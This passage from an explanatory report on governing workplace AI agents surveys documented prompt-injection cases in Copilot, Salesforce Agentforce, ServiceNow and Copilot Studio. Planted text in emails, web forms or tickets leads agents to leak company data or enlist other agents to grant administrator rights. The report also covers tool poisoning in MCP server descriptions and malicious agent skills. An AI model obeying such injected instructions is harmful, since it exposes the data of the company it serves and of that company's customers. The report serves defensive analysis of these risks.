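Eighteen months later, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click routes by which an email could make Copilot leak data. Microsoft had closed them between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). According to the same account, a documented block on outbound traffic failed, so a reviewer relying on the documentation would have credited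 Copilot with a protection it lacked. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted by Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. They work for Cato Networks, which sells AI security, but the repeated discovery of such routes does suggest that Microsoft has been closing them individually while the underlying weakness remains.

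Salesforce has had a similar experience with Agentforce, its product for building agents. Many Salesforce customers put a "Web-to-Lead" form on their websites, where anyone can enter their details as a prospective buyer. The entry goes directly into the customer database. When an employee later asks an agent to handle the enquiry, the agent reads a stranger's text while it has access to company records.

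Researchers have demonstrated data theft through this kind of form three times:

- In September 2025 Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, which exposed information about sales leads. The data could leave through an expired web domain that an attacker could take over. Salesforce secured the domain again and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to The Hacker News (2025).
- In April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak. Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions, Claw Times reported.
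- In September 2026 Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, which got around the control on untrusted addresses. Zenity had reported it in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, according to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

These cases involve both a flaw and the way the customer configured the agent. In SalesBleed, the flaw let data out, but the customer's settings determined how much data the agent could reach. Zenity's test extracted company names and deal sizes, and its researchers noted that they could have requested anything available to the agent's query tool. An agent with access only to new enquiries would have leaked much less through the same flaw. Zenity also argued that, outside Salesforce too, any agent that reads strangers' submissions, displays links or images and can query sensitive data is vulnerable to the same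 kind of attack.

In August 2025, Salesforce turned on human confirmation for its standard agent actions, including resetting a password and cancelling an order, according to its *Security Advisories*. Customers also create their own actions, and Salesforce could only recommend that they turn on confirmation for those.

Agents that users build in Copilot Studio have been open to the same sort of attack, through a flaw called ShareLeak. According to a report reposted on longform.social, Capsule found that text submitted through a SharePoint form could make such an agent send out company data, and that the data left even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. The machine-written entry in OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes ShareLeak and PipeLeak as exploited in practice, but the US cybersecurity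 agency CISA recorded exploitation of the Copilot Studio flaw as "none", according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). CISA's assessment is the better evidence, and the OECD's software may well have mistaken a researcher's demonstration for an attack.

### Agents that call other agents

Suppose a treasury employee has built an agent that updates suppliers' bank details when colleagues ask. Someone then lets the invoice agent call it, so that suppliers who change banks don't have to wait. The invoice agent can't change bank details on its own, and the treasury agent never reads email from outside the company. Once the two are connected, an outsider's email can change the account where the company sends a supplier's payments, even if a reviewer was right to approve each agent separately.

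ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support, and its Now Assist agents can find and enlist one another. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed that an attacker could exploit this even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection on. Costello set up one agent that sorted support tickets and another that could edit records, and used a low-privilege account to submit a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an administrator asked the harmless sorting agent to handle the ticket, it enlisted the other agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into one that the low-privilege account could read. In other tests, the agents gave an ordinary user administrator rights or emailed records to an outside address.

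The agents in this test ran with the rights of whoever started them, which is the usual fix for the confused deputy problem. Here it made matters worse because an administrator had started them. Running an agent with the end user's credentials stops a junior employee from using a senior employee's access just by asking an agent, but the junior employee can still plant text that a senior employee's agent will later read.

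ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation without changing the product, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. The settings responsible were mostly defaults. Agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team and could discover one another. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but much of its advice costs nothing to follow, such as requiring a person to confirm any action that edits records or sends email, and keeping agents with different jobs in separate teams.

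Copilot Studio has a comparable feature called Connected Agents, also on by default. According to eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, Zenity demonstrated attacks through this feature that required only basic skill at building agents. The article adds that administrators have limited visibility into the requests agents send each other. Checking every connection by hand soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, because ten agents have 90 possible one-way connections between them and a thousand have 999,000.

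### Agents that outlast their makers

In March the clerk moves to the sales department. After that, several things can go wrong without an attacker. If somebody promptly removes the clerk's access to the payment system, the agent stops working, and the company finds out when suppliers complain. If nobody does, the agent keeps changing payment records under a salesperson's name. It still emails the clerk about mismatched prices, but the clerk is busy learning a new job and may not read the messages. When the accounts team starts keeping contracts in a new folder, the agent keeps comparing invoices with the old prices.

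Microsoft calls an agent "orphaned" if its owner has left the organisation or has a deactivated account, and warns that such agents may keep running and reading data. The invoice agent wouldn't count as orphaned, because the clerk still works for the company and has an active account, so a search for agents whose owners' accounts are disabled would miss it. Such a search can find agents left behind by people who resign, but a large employer may have more people changing jobs internally than leaving.

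An agent can also be dangerous after people stop using it. Microsoft says that users can still call a published agent that has been idle for weeks, and that the agent may hold a working connection under its maker's credentials. Microsoft lists both orphaned and dormant agents among the misconfigurations it has observed, which is good evidence that they exist but not that they are common or have caused losses.

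A product review is poorly suited to preventing this, because the annual renewal is about the vendor and would not normally cover staff moves in the customer's accounts department.

### Could a better product review have caught these problems?

Researchers demonstrated all the problems in the table below, and none has a confirmed victim. One of them, a flaw called BodySnatcher, let an intruder impersonate any ServiceNow user with only that person's email address and then create a powerful agent. ServiceNow has patched it, according to Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026).

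| Case | What an attacker could reach | Cause | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Work data available to Microsoft 365 Copilot | Product flaw | Patched |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Sales leads in Salesforce | Product flaw; the agent's access set how much could leak | Patched |
| Enlisted agents, 2025 | ServiceNow records, outside email and administrator rights | Permitted configuration | Documentation updated |
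| Tenable's travel agent, 2025 | Card details and prices (dummy data) | Permitted configuration, plus prompt injection | No patch described by Tenable |
| BodySnatcher, 2026 | Any user's identity in ServiceNow | Product flaw | Patched |
| ShareLeak, 2026 | Company data available to a Copilot Studio agent | Product flaw; the agent's access set how much could leak | Patched |
| PipeLeak, 2026 | Customer records in Salesforce | Unsafe default for email actions; the agent's access set how much could leak | Confirmation made the default |
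| SalesBleed, 2026 | Customer records in Salesforce | Product flaw; the agent's access set how much could leak | Patched |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Work emails, chats and files available to Copilot | Product flaws | Patched |

The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because these attacks are designed to go unnoticed and a company that finds one of its agents badly configured has little reason to publicize it. At least one platform of this kind has apparently been breached. In June 2026, ServiceNow disclosed that someone seemed to have exploited a bug in one of its interfaces to reach customers' data (Fadilpašić, 2026, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*). But the bug was apparently an ordinary software flaw, and no public evidence connects the intrusion with an agent.

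Product review could reasonably be expected to cover these flaws, because they were in the product before any particular customer built anything, and a vendor's fix usually reached every customer. But a customer's own reviewers would rarely have found them. BeyondTrust's team spent months taking Copilot Studio apart to understand how it works, which a procurement office with a questionnaire won't do. Reviewers can still ask how the vendor tests for prompt injection, how quickly it fixes flaws that outsiders report, and how often similar flaws have come back.

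A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the product in the configurations it permits. Sometimes the reviewer can solve this by insisting that the product not permit them. For example, a company can block maker credentials for every agent, and probably should.

More often, the same setting is right for one agent and wrong for another. Tenable's travel agent should not have been able to edit prices, but editing prices is most of a hotel pricing agent's job. The treasury agent must be able to change bank details. Whether a permission is dangerous depends on what the agent is for, who can send it text and which other agents can call it, and the product's reviewer knows none of this when deciding whether to approve the product. Forbidding the permission for every agent would make the reviewer's job possible, but it would also remove much of the reason for buying the product.

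### What approval still bounds

The clearest limit that approval still sets is on hosting, because nothing the clerk writes in the agent's instructions can move it to another data centre. Pluto Security's guide to securing Copilot Studio makes a similar division, with Microsoft managing the infrastructure that runs the agents and the customer owning their configuration.

The separation between customers has also held up well. In the prompt injection cases, data leaked through the victim's own assistant or agent, and no customer's agent accessed another customer's records. BeyondTrust's researchers looked for weaknesses in how Copilot Studio stores agents and were pleased to find that each environment has its own data store, with access controls on individual rows.

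Conditions on the approval can also limit which connectors agents can use and whether they can write. Suppose administrators block 12 of the 20 connectors, make six read-only and leave two that can write. The number of possible settings falls from 3.5 billion to 2^6 × 3^2, or 576. These limits help even if nobody reviews all 576 settings, because an agent cannot use a blocked connector even when an email contains injected instructions to do so.

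Copilot Studio also offers a general-purpose action called HTTP Request, which lets an agent contact web addresses directly. Microsoft warns that makers can use it to bypass the controls built into ordinary connectors, and advises administrators to restrict it. If a company blocks the payment connector but leaves HTTP Request available, its agents may still be able to reach the payment system.

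## What do plugin stores show about reviewing each add-on?

Companies had a similar problem with web browsers long before AI agents. A security team reviews Chrome before approving it, but staff can then install *extensions*, small programs by outside authors that block advertisements, check grammar or add an AI assistant. Many extensions can read every page a user opens, which may include the payroll system. Business applications also accept add-ons, and the people who approved the applications never saw the add-ons' code.

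Platform owners responded by creating stores, where they check each add-on before the public can install it. Google's Chrome Web Store is the largest store for browser extensions, and researchers have studied it closely. If reviewing each add-on works there, a company might reasonably want to review each agent the same way.

### How a store handles an extension

To submit an extension to the Chrome Web Store, a developer opens a publisher account and provides a description, screenshots and a statement of how the extension treats users' data. Contact details are optional, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*, so the publisher's name may not identify anybody. In April 2026 the security firm Socket found 108 malicious extensions, under five publisher names, that all sent stolen data to the same infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *108 Malicious Chrome Extensions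 Steal Google and Telegram Data, Affecting 20,000 Users* (2026).

Every extension contains a *manifest*, a file that lists the permissions it requests. Chrome withholds certain sensitive functions from an extension that hasn't declared them, as Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador explain in *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024). The PDF tool has to read the page on screen, but a reviewer should ask why it also requests the user's browsing history.

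Google then reviews the submission, partly by machine and partly by hand. This takes a few days for most extensions, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*. Reviewers look harder at new developers, dangerous permissions and large changes to the code, and they must verify that the extension needs each permission it requests. Developers aren't allowed to disguise their code. The finished package carries a digital signature, which lets the browser confirm where it came from and that nobody has altered it, but doesn't show that the code is harmless.

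Google also reviews new versions, according to its *Check on your review status*, and periodically rechecks published extensions. For a minor violation, the developer usually gets 7 to 30 days to fix it. For a more serious one, Google removes the extension from the store. If the problem remains for several weeks, Chrome disables installed copies, though users can turn them back on. If Google finds malware, Chrome disables every copy and users can't turn them back on.

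### What researchers found in Google's store

Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (June 2024) reported that less than 1% of that year's installs were found to include malware. This is a good record, but the figure leaves out malware that Google had not yet found, and finding it has often taken a long time.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) measured the delay using a daily archive of the store that began in July 2020. It identified 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware by May 2023. Google removed them an average of 380 days after their last update, and some may have been malicious before that update. At that pace, much of the malware that people installed in early 2024 would not have shown up in Google's June figure. The removed extensions had 280 million users in total, counting each person once for every extension they had installed.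 Ratings did not help users spot the malware, since malicious and harmless extensions both had a median of about five stars out of five.

Moreno and colleagues collected 366,617 extensions over four years, along with Google's labels showing which ones it had taken down and why. By March 2024, 52% of the extensions were no longer in the store, and Google had taken down 79% of those. Google had therefore removed about 41% of the extensions collected, so the review process clearly has a large effect.

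The same researchers found 17,021 extensions still available that closely resembled ones Google had taken down. Their method looks for lookalikes, so it can't measure how much original malware gets through. Many of the lookalikes were fairly trivial, and 83% of those in the largest groups just replaced the new-tab page. The finding is still troubling, because recognising copies of banned extensions ought to be the easiest part of review. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions that shared background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations, on three separate dates over two months.

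### Extensions that turn malicious later

Attackers can take over an extension that has already passed its first review and that people trust, then make it malicious. In the Cyberhaven breach, attackers tampered with extensions that 2.6 million people had installed, and another campaign of this kind affected at least 3.2 million, according to *Beware EviLLM* (2026).

Some attackers build the trusted extension themselves. A group called ShadyPanda ran extensions that worked normally while they gained users, then pushed out spyware in mid-2024. The extensions were installed over 4.3 million times in total, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025). Attackers can also buy an existing extension. QuickLens had about 7,000 users and a "Featured" badge from Google when it changed owners in early February 2026. On 17 February the new owner sent users a malicious update that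 asked for more permissions, according to TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets*.

Google reviews updates as well as new extensions, so its reviewers could have stopped these updates but didn't. The Record reported that the security firm ExtensionTotal recommends that organisations block automatic updates and allow only versions they have approved. That would have protected a company from QuickLens's new owner. It would also delay fixes to legitimate extensions, so somebody has to keep approving new versions.

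### Apps that already have access

Many add-ons run on their vendor's servers rather than the user's computer. They reach the customer's data through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your Google or Microsoft account. When the user clicks "Allow", the platform issues the app a *token*, a digital key that works without the user's password. Anyone who steals the token can use it too.

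Drift was an AI chat agent for sales enquiries, owned by the software company Salesloft. Its customers connected it to their Salesforce databases, and Drift held a token for each connection. From March to June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The Record reported that the attacker later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to copy large amounts of customer data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems.

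CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Google's investigators knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed a loss. Companies have little reason to disclose one voluntarily, so the true number is probably between the two.

Salesforce correctly said that its core platform had no flaw, so a customer could have reviewed Salesforce perfectly and still lost its data. Reviewing Drift's code when it joined Salesforce's app store wouldn't have prevented the theft either, because the attacker used access that customers had deliberately given to Drift. Central removal helped. The attacks stopped after Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token at once on 20 August, but by then the attacker had had at least ten days to steal data.

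Drift's customers knew they were using Drift, but Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had no contract with the small AI vendor Context.ai and hadn't listed it as a supplier. A Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's office tool with a corporate Google account and given it broad permission to read the company's Google Workspace, according to Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*.

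Trend Micro reported that password-stealing malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the compromised tool to take over a Vercel employee's Google account, then got into the employee's Vercel account and some internal systems. The attacker then read settings, which can include passwords and keys, stored for a limited number of customers' projects. Vercel disclosed the breach in April and closed the incident on 16 October.

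Forrester, a research firm, blames the common assumption that a tool is a third party only if the company pays for it. It recommends reviewing any outside application that can read company data, whatever the commercial terms. This is good advice, and companies can find many of these applications in their login records. The advice also applies to the invoice agent, which gets lasting access through the clerk's own sign-ins, without a purchase order that would alert anyone.

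### Add-ons for AI

OpenAI let outside developers write plugins for ChatGPT in 2023, then replaced them with custom GPTs, which any subscriber could build and offer in a public store. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shen and colleagues examined 755,297 custom GPTs and identified 2,051, about one in 370, that broke OpenAI's policies, for example by leaking private data or producing harmful content. Custom GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, so a bad one has no direct access to the user's own files, but newer add-ons often have that access.

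#### MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to find and use outside tools. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or booking a meeting. The server sends the AI model a description of each tool, and the model selects which one to use. Several public registries list servers, usually with much less checking than Google gives an extension.

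Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries. They found that an attacker could sometimes take over an existing listing, for instance by claiming a GitHub name that its owner had given up. Their scanner found 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned.

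The best evidence on whether servers stay the same is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or internet address. About 41% had made at least one change without altering any identifier that would alert a user. Most of these "silent" changes were probably harmless, because rewriting a description counts as one. More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious, and most were surely routine, but the registry has no way to distinguish a routine move from a takeover. It also keeps no record of changes to the servers' tools.

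In *tool poisoning*, an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Studies disagree about how common it is. Hasan and colleagues found it in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), while Kraishan found no cases in 14,353. They used different detectors, and Kraishan's looked for known patterns of wording, so it would miss well-disguised instructions. Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's alarms by hand and found that only 56% were real. After correcting for this, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of servers had a serious weakness, most often because they accepted connections without a login.

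#### Agent skills

An *agent skill* is a package of written instructions for doing a particular job, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. A skill for filing expenses might specify which form to open and how to name the receipts. Skills generally run with all the access of the person who installed them.

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Automated checks flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated environments containing fake passwords and keys to see whether a skill would send those credentials anywhere. They then inspected by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of all the skills collected. They traced more than half of the 157 to one attacker. One malicious skill posed as a calculator while giving an outsider control of the user's computer. The registries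 removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, has a public registry called ClawHub. To publish a skill there, an author needed only a text file and an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February, security researchers had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers had also inflated download counts, so choosing the most popular skill could have made a user less safe.

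OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check published skills and rescan them daily, but conceded that this was "not a silver bullet", according to *SoK* (2026). *MalSkills* (2026) still found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claimed to run security checks, including ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (2026) confirmed 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts. Since so few accounts published so many, stricter identity checks might help at least as much as better scanning, though a determined attacker can open more accounts.

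*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 65,175 skills by June, and that 78% of them had neither a star nor a comment. The registry's three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. To find out which scanner to believe, two annotators with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills they thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 22%. The annotators also wanted a closer look at about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged. These percentages come from a small pool of older skills, and a skill that deserves a closer look isn't necessarily malicious. Still, they suggest that a company shouldn't treat a clean scan as a review.

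### Would a store work for agents?

Store review works best when many people install the same item, the item changes only with a new version, and its publisher is identifiable. The invoice agent only partly meets these conditions.

| What a store relies on | A Chrome extension | The clerk's invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A named publisher | An account that may conceal who runs it | An employee the company knows |
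| Declared permissions | A manifest that Chrome enforces | Connectors and actions, which may allow too much |
| Review at submission | Before anyone can install it | None, unless the clerk offers the agent to the whole company |
| A signed package | The same code for every user of a version | No package; the clerk can rewrite the instructions at any time |
| Review of updates | Every new version | None by default |
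| Removal | Google can disable every copy | An administrator can turn it off, if anyone knows it exists |

The company knows who makes its agents and can phone them, which is an advantage over Google. In most other ways its position is worse. A two-hour review of an extension with 100,000 users protects all of them, while two hours on the invoice agent protects one clerk's work until the clerk next edits the agent. Even an agent that nobody edits is harder to judge in advance than an extension, because the model chooses the steps. There may also be far more agents to review. Hsu and colleagues counted 124,094 extensions in the whole Chrome store in February 2023, with about 2,700 new ones a month. Users of GenAI.mil built 103,000 agents in about five weeks.

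Stores also look mainly for dishonest publishers. The accounts clerk is honest, so the likely problem is a mistake, such as an overly broad permission. Stores have a poor record with honest mistakes. Hsu and colleagues followed extensions that other researchers had reported as vulnerable in 2021, most of them apparently made by well-meaning developers. Two years later, half were still in the store and still vulnerable.

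Defenders of the store model can fairly reply that a company can start by reviewing the connectors and skills that agents share, which behave much more like extensions than whole agents do. If 400 agents use the same payment connector, one reviewer can check who publishes it, what it can change and where it sends data. If the connector lets agents edit bank details and only the treasury team needs that, the reviewer can ask for a second version that doesn't allow it. Copilot Studio's catalogue review already does something similar for agents that makers offer to the whole company.

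Reviewing the most popular add-ons first would make the work more manageable. On ClawHub, the top 1% of skills (about 650) accounted for 21% of downloads in June, and the top 10% for 47%. But more than half of downloads were spread over the other 58,000 or so skills, so a company would probably have to block skills it hasn't reviewed, at least for agents with access to anything sensitive.

The company also has to make sure agents keep using what the reviewer approved. For a skill or a server that runs on its own computers, it can save the approved version and refuse any other. Kraishan recommends this, and also recommends requiring fresh consent when a server moves to a new host. A remote server is harder to control, because its owner can change the code without changing the address.

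Reviewing shared parts this way would catch connectors built to deceive and many built carelessly, and the company could withdraw a bad one from every agent at once, as Salesforce did with Drift. But the review wouldn't determine what each agent should do with its parts. A payment connector that works as its reviewer expected will still mark a fraudulent invoice as ready to pay if the agent sends that command.

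## What did low-code automation show about letting staff build their own tools?

Staff were building their own tools inside approved software, usually spreadsheets, long before AI agents were available to them. The industry calls this *end-user computing*, meaning people write the programs they need without going through the IT department.

Regulation pushed companies to find out which of these files mattered. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting, and those controls often depended on spreadsheets. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, told the largest banks that spreadsheets used for risk data needed safeguards such as an end-user computing policy. Banks typically keep an inventory of important files, give each one an owner and grade it by the damage an error could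 do. Independent testing and a log of changes are required for a spreadsheet that feeds the published accounts, but not for a low-risk file such as a holiday rota.

In 2012, a JPMorgan trading desk in London lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank's task force later reported that the model measuring the desk's risk ran on a series of spreadsheets, and that staff copied and pasted data between them. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet gave 2/10, or 20%, instead of 2/5, or 40%. Halving the apparent volatility made the desk's positions look safer than they were. The trades caused the loss, but the error weakened a check that might have limited them, and the bank's reviewers had approved the model.

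### The Power Apps exposure

People normally look at a spreadsheet's answer before acting on it, but software built on a *low-code platform* can act by itself. These platforms let people build software by arranging ready-made parts on a screen, with little or no programming. Microsoft's Power Platform includes Power Apps for building apps and Power Automate for building workflows, sequences of steps that run automatically. It also includes Copilot Studio, where the accounts clerk built the invoice agent.

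In 2021 Power Apps also let customers build *portals*, public websites that display data from a company's database. A county might use one to book vaccinations, with clinics' opening times public and patients' names private. *By Design* (2021), a report by the security firm UpGuard, describes how such portals exposed 38 million records. These included vaccination appointments, data from Indiana's COVID-19 contact tracing, and about 253,000 apparent Social Security numbers held by the trucking company J.B. Hunt. UpGuard notified 47 organisations, including American Airlines, Ford, Maryland's health department and Microsoft itself.

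The cause was a default setting. A portal displayed data through *lists*, which drew on database tables. The tables had permissions that kept anonymous visitors out, but a list ignored them unless the person building the portal turned on a separate option. The builder could also turn on a feed that let other programs fetch the list's contents. Turning on the feed without the permissions option published the whole list to anyone who found its address, and the addresses followed an easily guessed pattern.

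UpGuard reported this to Microsoft on 24 June 2021. Five days later Microsoft closed the case because it had determined that the behaviour was "by design". The software did work as Microsoft had documented it, and the documentation included a warning. UpGuard agreed that it wasn't strictly a vulnerability, but it had found over a thousand open lists across a few hundred portals, and it spent the next few weeks contacting their owners. Microsoft later alerted its government customers, released a tool that checks portals for open lists, and turned the permissions on by default for new portals.

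Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their apps without noticing the problem. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on reviewing staff-built tools one at a time. Indiana also had to get access logs from Microsoft to confirm that only UpGuard had taken its data.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, attributes the exposure to non-technical developers who lacked the expertise to change the default setting. But UpGuard's account doesn't establish who built the portals. Microsoft's own teams also left the default setting in place, in one case exposing 332,000 payroll contacts, so staff at other organizations are likely to do the same.

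The new default prevented one mistake but not others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration Leads to Data Exposure* reports that AppOmni found millions of exposed records on sites built with Power Pages, the successor to portals. Permissions were working on these sites, but the owners had given too much access to anonymous visitors or to anyone who registered. A service provider for Britain's National Health Service exposed over 1.1 million records this way.

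### Environments and data policies

Several controls let companies limit what staff build on the Power Platform without reviewing each app, and some are older than the 2021 exposure. The most basic is the *environment*, a workspace with its own apps, data and rules. A company can keep the finance department's apps in one environment and staff experiments in another.

Every company also gets a default environment, which all its users share. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Power Platform environments* explains that new users of Power Apps automatically become makers there. An employee who has never heard of environments will therefore build in the default one, which is the hardest to control strictly because everyone uses it.

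Administrators apply data policies to these environments. Under Microsoft's *Connector classification*, a policy sorts connectors into three groups: Business, Non-Business and Blocked. Nobody can use a Blocked connector. An app can combine several Business connectors or several Non-Business ones, but it can't mix the two. Business and Non-Business are only labels, so an administrator can let apps use any two connectors together by putting both in the same one of these groups.

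Suppose a retailer keeps customer details in Salesforce, and an administrator puts the Salesforce and Outlook connectors in the Business group and Facebook in Non-Business. A marketing assistant tries to build a workflow that welcomes each new customer by name on the retailer's Facebook page, but the platform's rules prevent saving it. The assistant then builds one that emails each new customer's record to an outside mailing agency. The rules allow this because Salesforce and Outlook are in the same group, and the customer data still leaves the company.

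The administrator could move Outlook to the Non-Business group, but then no workflow could email the sales team about a new customer. An ordinary data policy can't block Outlook altogether, because Microsoft exempts connectors it considers essential, including Outlook, SharePoint and Teams. Microsoft suggests adding a rule to the company's mail server instead. The Power Platform puts a hidden label on emails that apps and workflows send, and the server can use the label to stop those emails from leaving the company, with exceptions for approved workflows. This is a decent solution, but Microsoft's *Email exfiltration controls for connectors* notes that it isn't available in the separate clouds for the US Defense Department and for government customers with stricter security requirements.

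Data policies have another gap: *custom connectors*, which makers write to reach services that Microsoft's catalogue doesn't cover. Apps can combine custom connectors with either group unless an administrator has set a rule for them. One workflow could send customer records through a custom connector to an in-house service, and another could fetch them from there and post them to Facebook. Each workflow would comply with the policy. OWASP advises companies to watch for data that leaves through several hops like this.

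Microsoft's advice about new connectors is also inconsistent. *Connector classification* tells administrators not to block them by default, while Microsoft's guide to securing the default environment recommends blocking them until someone has reviewed them. The stricter advice seems right for a workspace where every employee can build tools.

After an administrator changes a policy, the platform finds and suspends existing apps and workflows that break it. Microsoft's *Data policies* gives the delay as under an hour in most cases and up to 24 hours in the most extreme ones. A company that discovers a workflow leaking data should therefore switch it off directly rather than wait for a new policy to suspend it.

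Microsoft has been working on a replacement for the groups. Its *Advanced connector policies (preview)* describes an allowlist that keeps every connector off until an administrator allows it. An administrator can allow only some of a connector's actions, and can block even Outlook in environments with Microsoft's extra management features turned on. Microsoft dropped the Business and Non-Business categories, which companies had relied on for years, because they weren't "deemed effective in policy management".

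However, an allowlist doesn't stop an app from combining the connectors it allows. If the retailer allows both Salesforce and Facebook in one environment, an app there can use them together unless the older policy also stays in force. Allowing each in a different environment might work better. The new policies also don't yet cover custom connectors or direct web requests. Microsoft announced the policies' general release for 4 June 2026 but later disabled the feature and promised a new date, according to itelio, which reposted the notice.

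By default, makers can't share an app with "Everyone", a group that includes any guest who has ever logged in to the company's system. Administrators can also cap how many people a maker can share something with. Apps, like agents, can remain after their makers leave, so companies also need to find the ones without owners and reassign or delete them.

### Microsoft's case for using the same controls on agents

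Microsoft argues that a company with these controls already has most of what it needs to govern agents. Its *Evolving Power Platform Governance for AI Agents* says existing governance models can be "reused and evolved". Its *The CIO Playbook to Governing AI Agents in a Low-Code World* recommends extending the same environments, data policies and review teams to agents built in Copilot Studio.

The controls companies already use for low-code workflows are a sensible place to start with agents. An agent in Copilot Studio uses the same connectors as a workflow, and administrators already know how to restrict them. A company that built a separate system for agents would have to maintain two sets of rules for the same payment connector, and those rules would eventually conflict.

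Data policies can now also control agent-specific features. According to Microsoft, administrators can stop makers from publishing agents that use public websites as knowledge, work without a login, or start automatically when an event occurs. To prevent agents from starting automatically, an administrator blocks a connector called Microsoft Copilot Studio. The same name appears on Microsoft's list of connectors that a data policy can't block, so an administrator should test the block before relying on it.

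But the old rules didn't apply to agents automatically. As with the portals in 2021, somebody had to know to switch the protection on. Until early 2025, an administrator who had created a data policy had to run separate commands to enforce it on agents. The default, "Disabled", meant that Copilot Studio made no policy checks on published agents, according to a repost of Microsoft's notice in cloudscout.one's *Copilot Studio* (2025). A company could have blocked a connector for its apps while its agents kept using it. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot data loss prevention policy enforcement for Copilot Studio* describes how Microsoft made enforcement the default in stages by March 2025 and ended exemptions for individual agents.

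Microsoft's own employees had built tens of thousands of apps and workflows in the company's default environment, and administrators had to choose between rules too loose for sensitive work and rules that stopped people from building anything useful. Microsoft's *Personal Developer Environments* explains that the company now creates a private environment for each employee the first time they build something. By April 2025 it had stopped using the default environment for new work, and it now has more than 100,000 personal environments. Each has a known owner, and administrators apply rules to all of them as a group. Microsoft automatically deletes any Copilot agent outside an approved environment.

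The company's IT department applies further rules to agents. Employees can share an agent from a personal environment with up to ten people, according to Microsoft, but publishing it more widely requires a review. When employees leave, Microsoft deletes the agents they owned. Teams must periodically confirm that they still need their agents.

Microsoft calls the move to personal environments a "resounding success". Its main evidence is that staff created 32% more new workflows in one month than in the month before, which suggests that the controls didn't discourage people from building but doesn't show that the workflows were safe. If staff create 32% more workflows and each one is 20% less likely to cause an incident, incidents still rise by about 6% (1.32 × 0.8 = 1.056). Microsoft's accounts of its own experience don't count incidents before or after the change.

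Microsoft also claims that a faulty workflow affects only its own environment. That may be true of data stored there, but a workflow in a private environment can still email thousands of customers or overwrite records in Salesforce.

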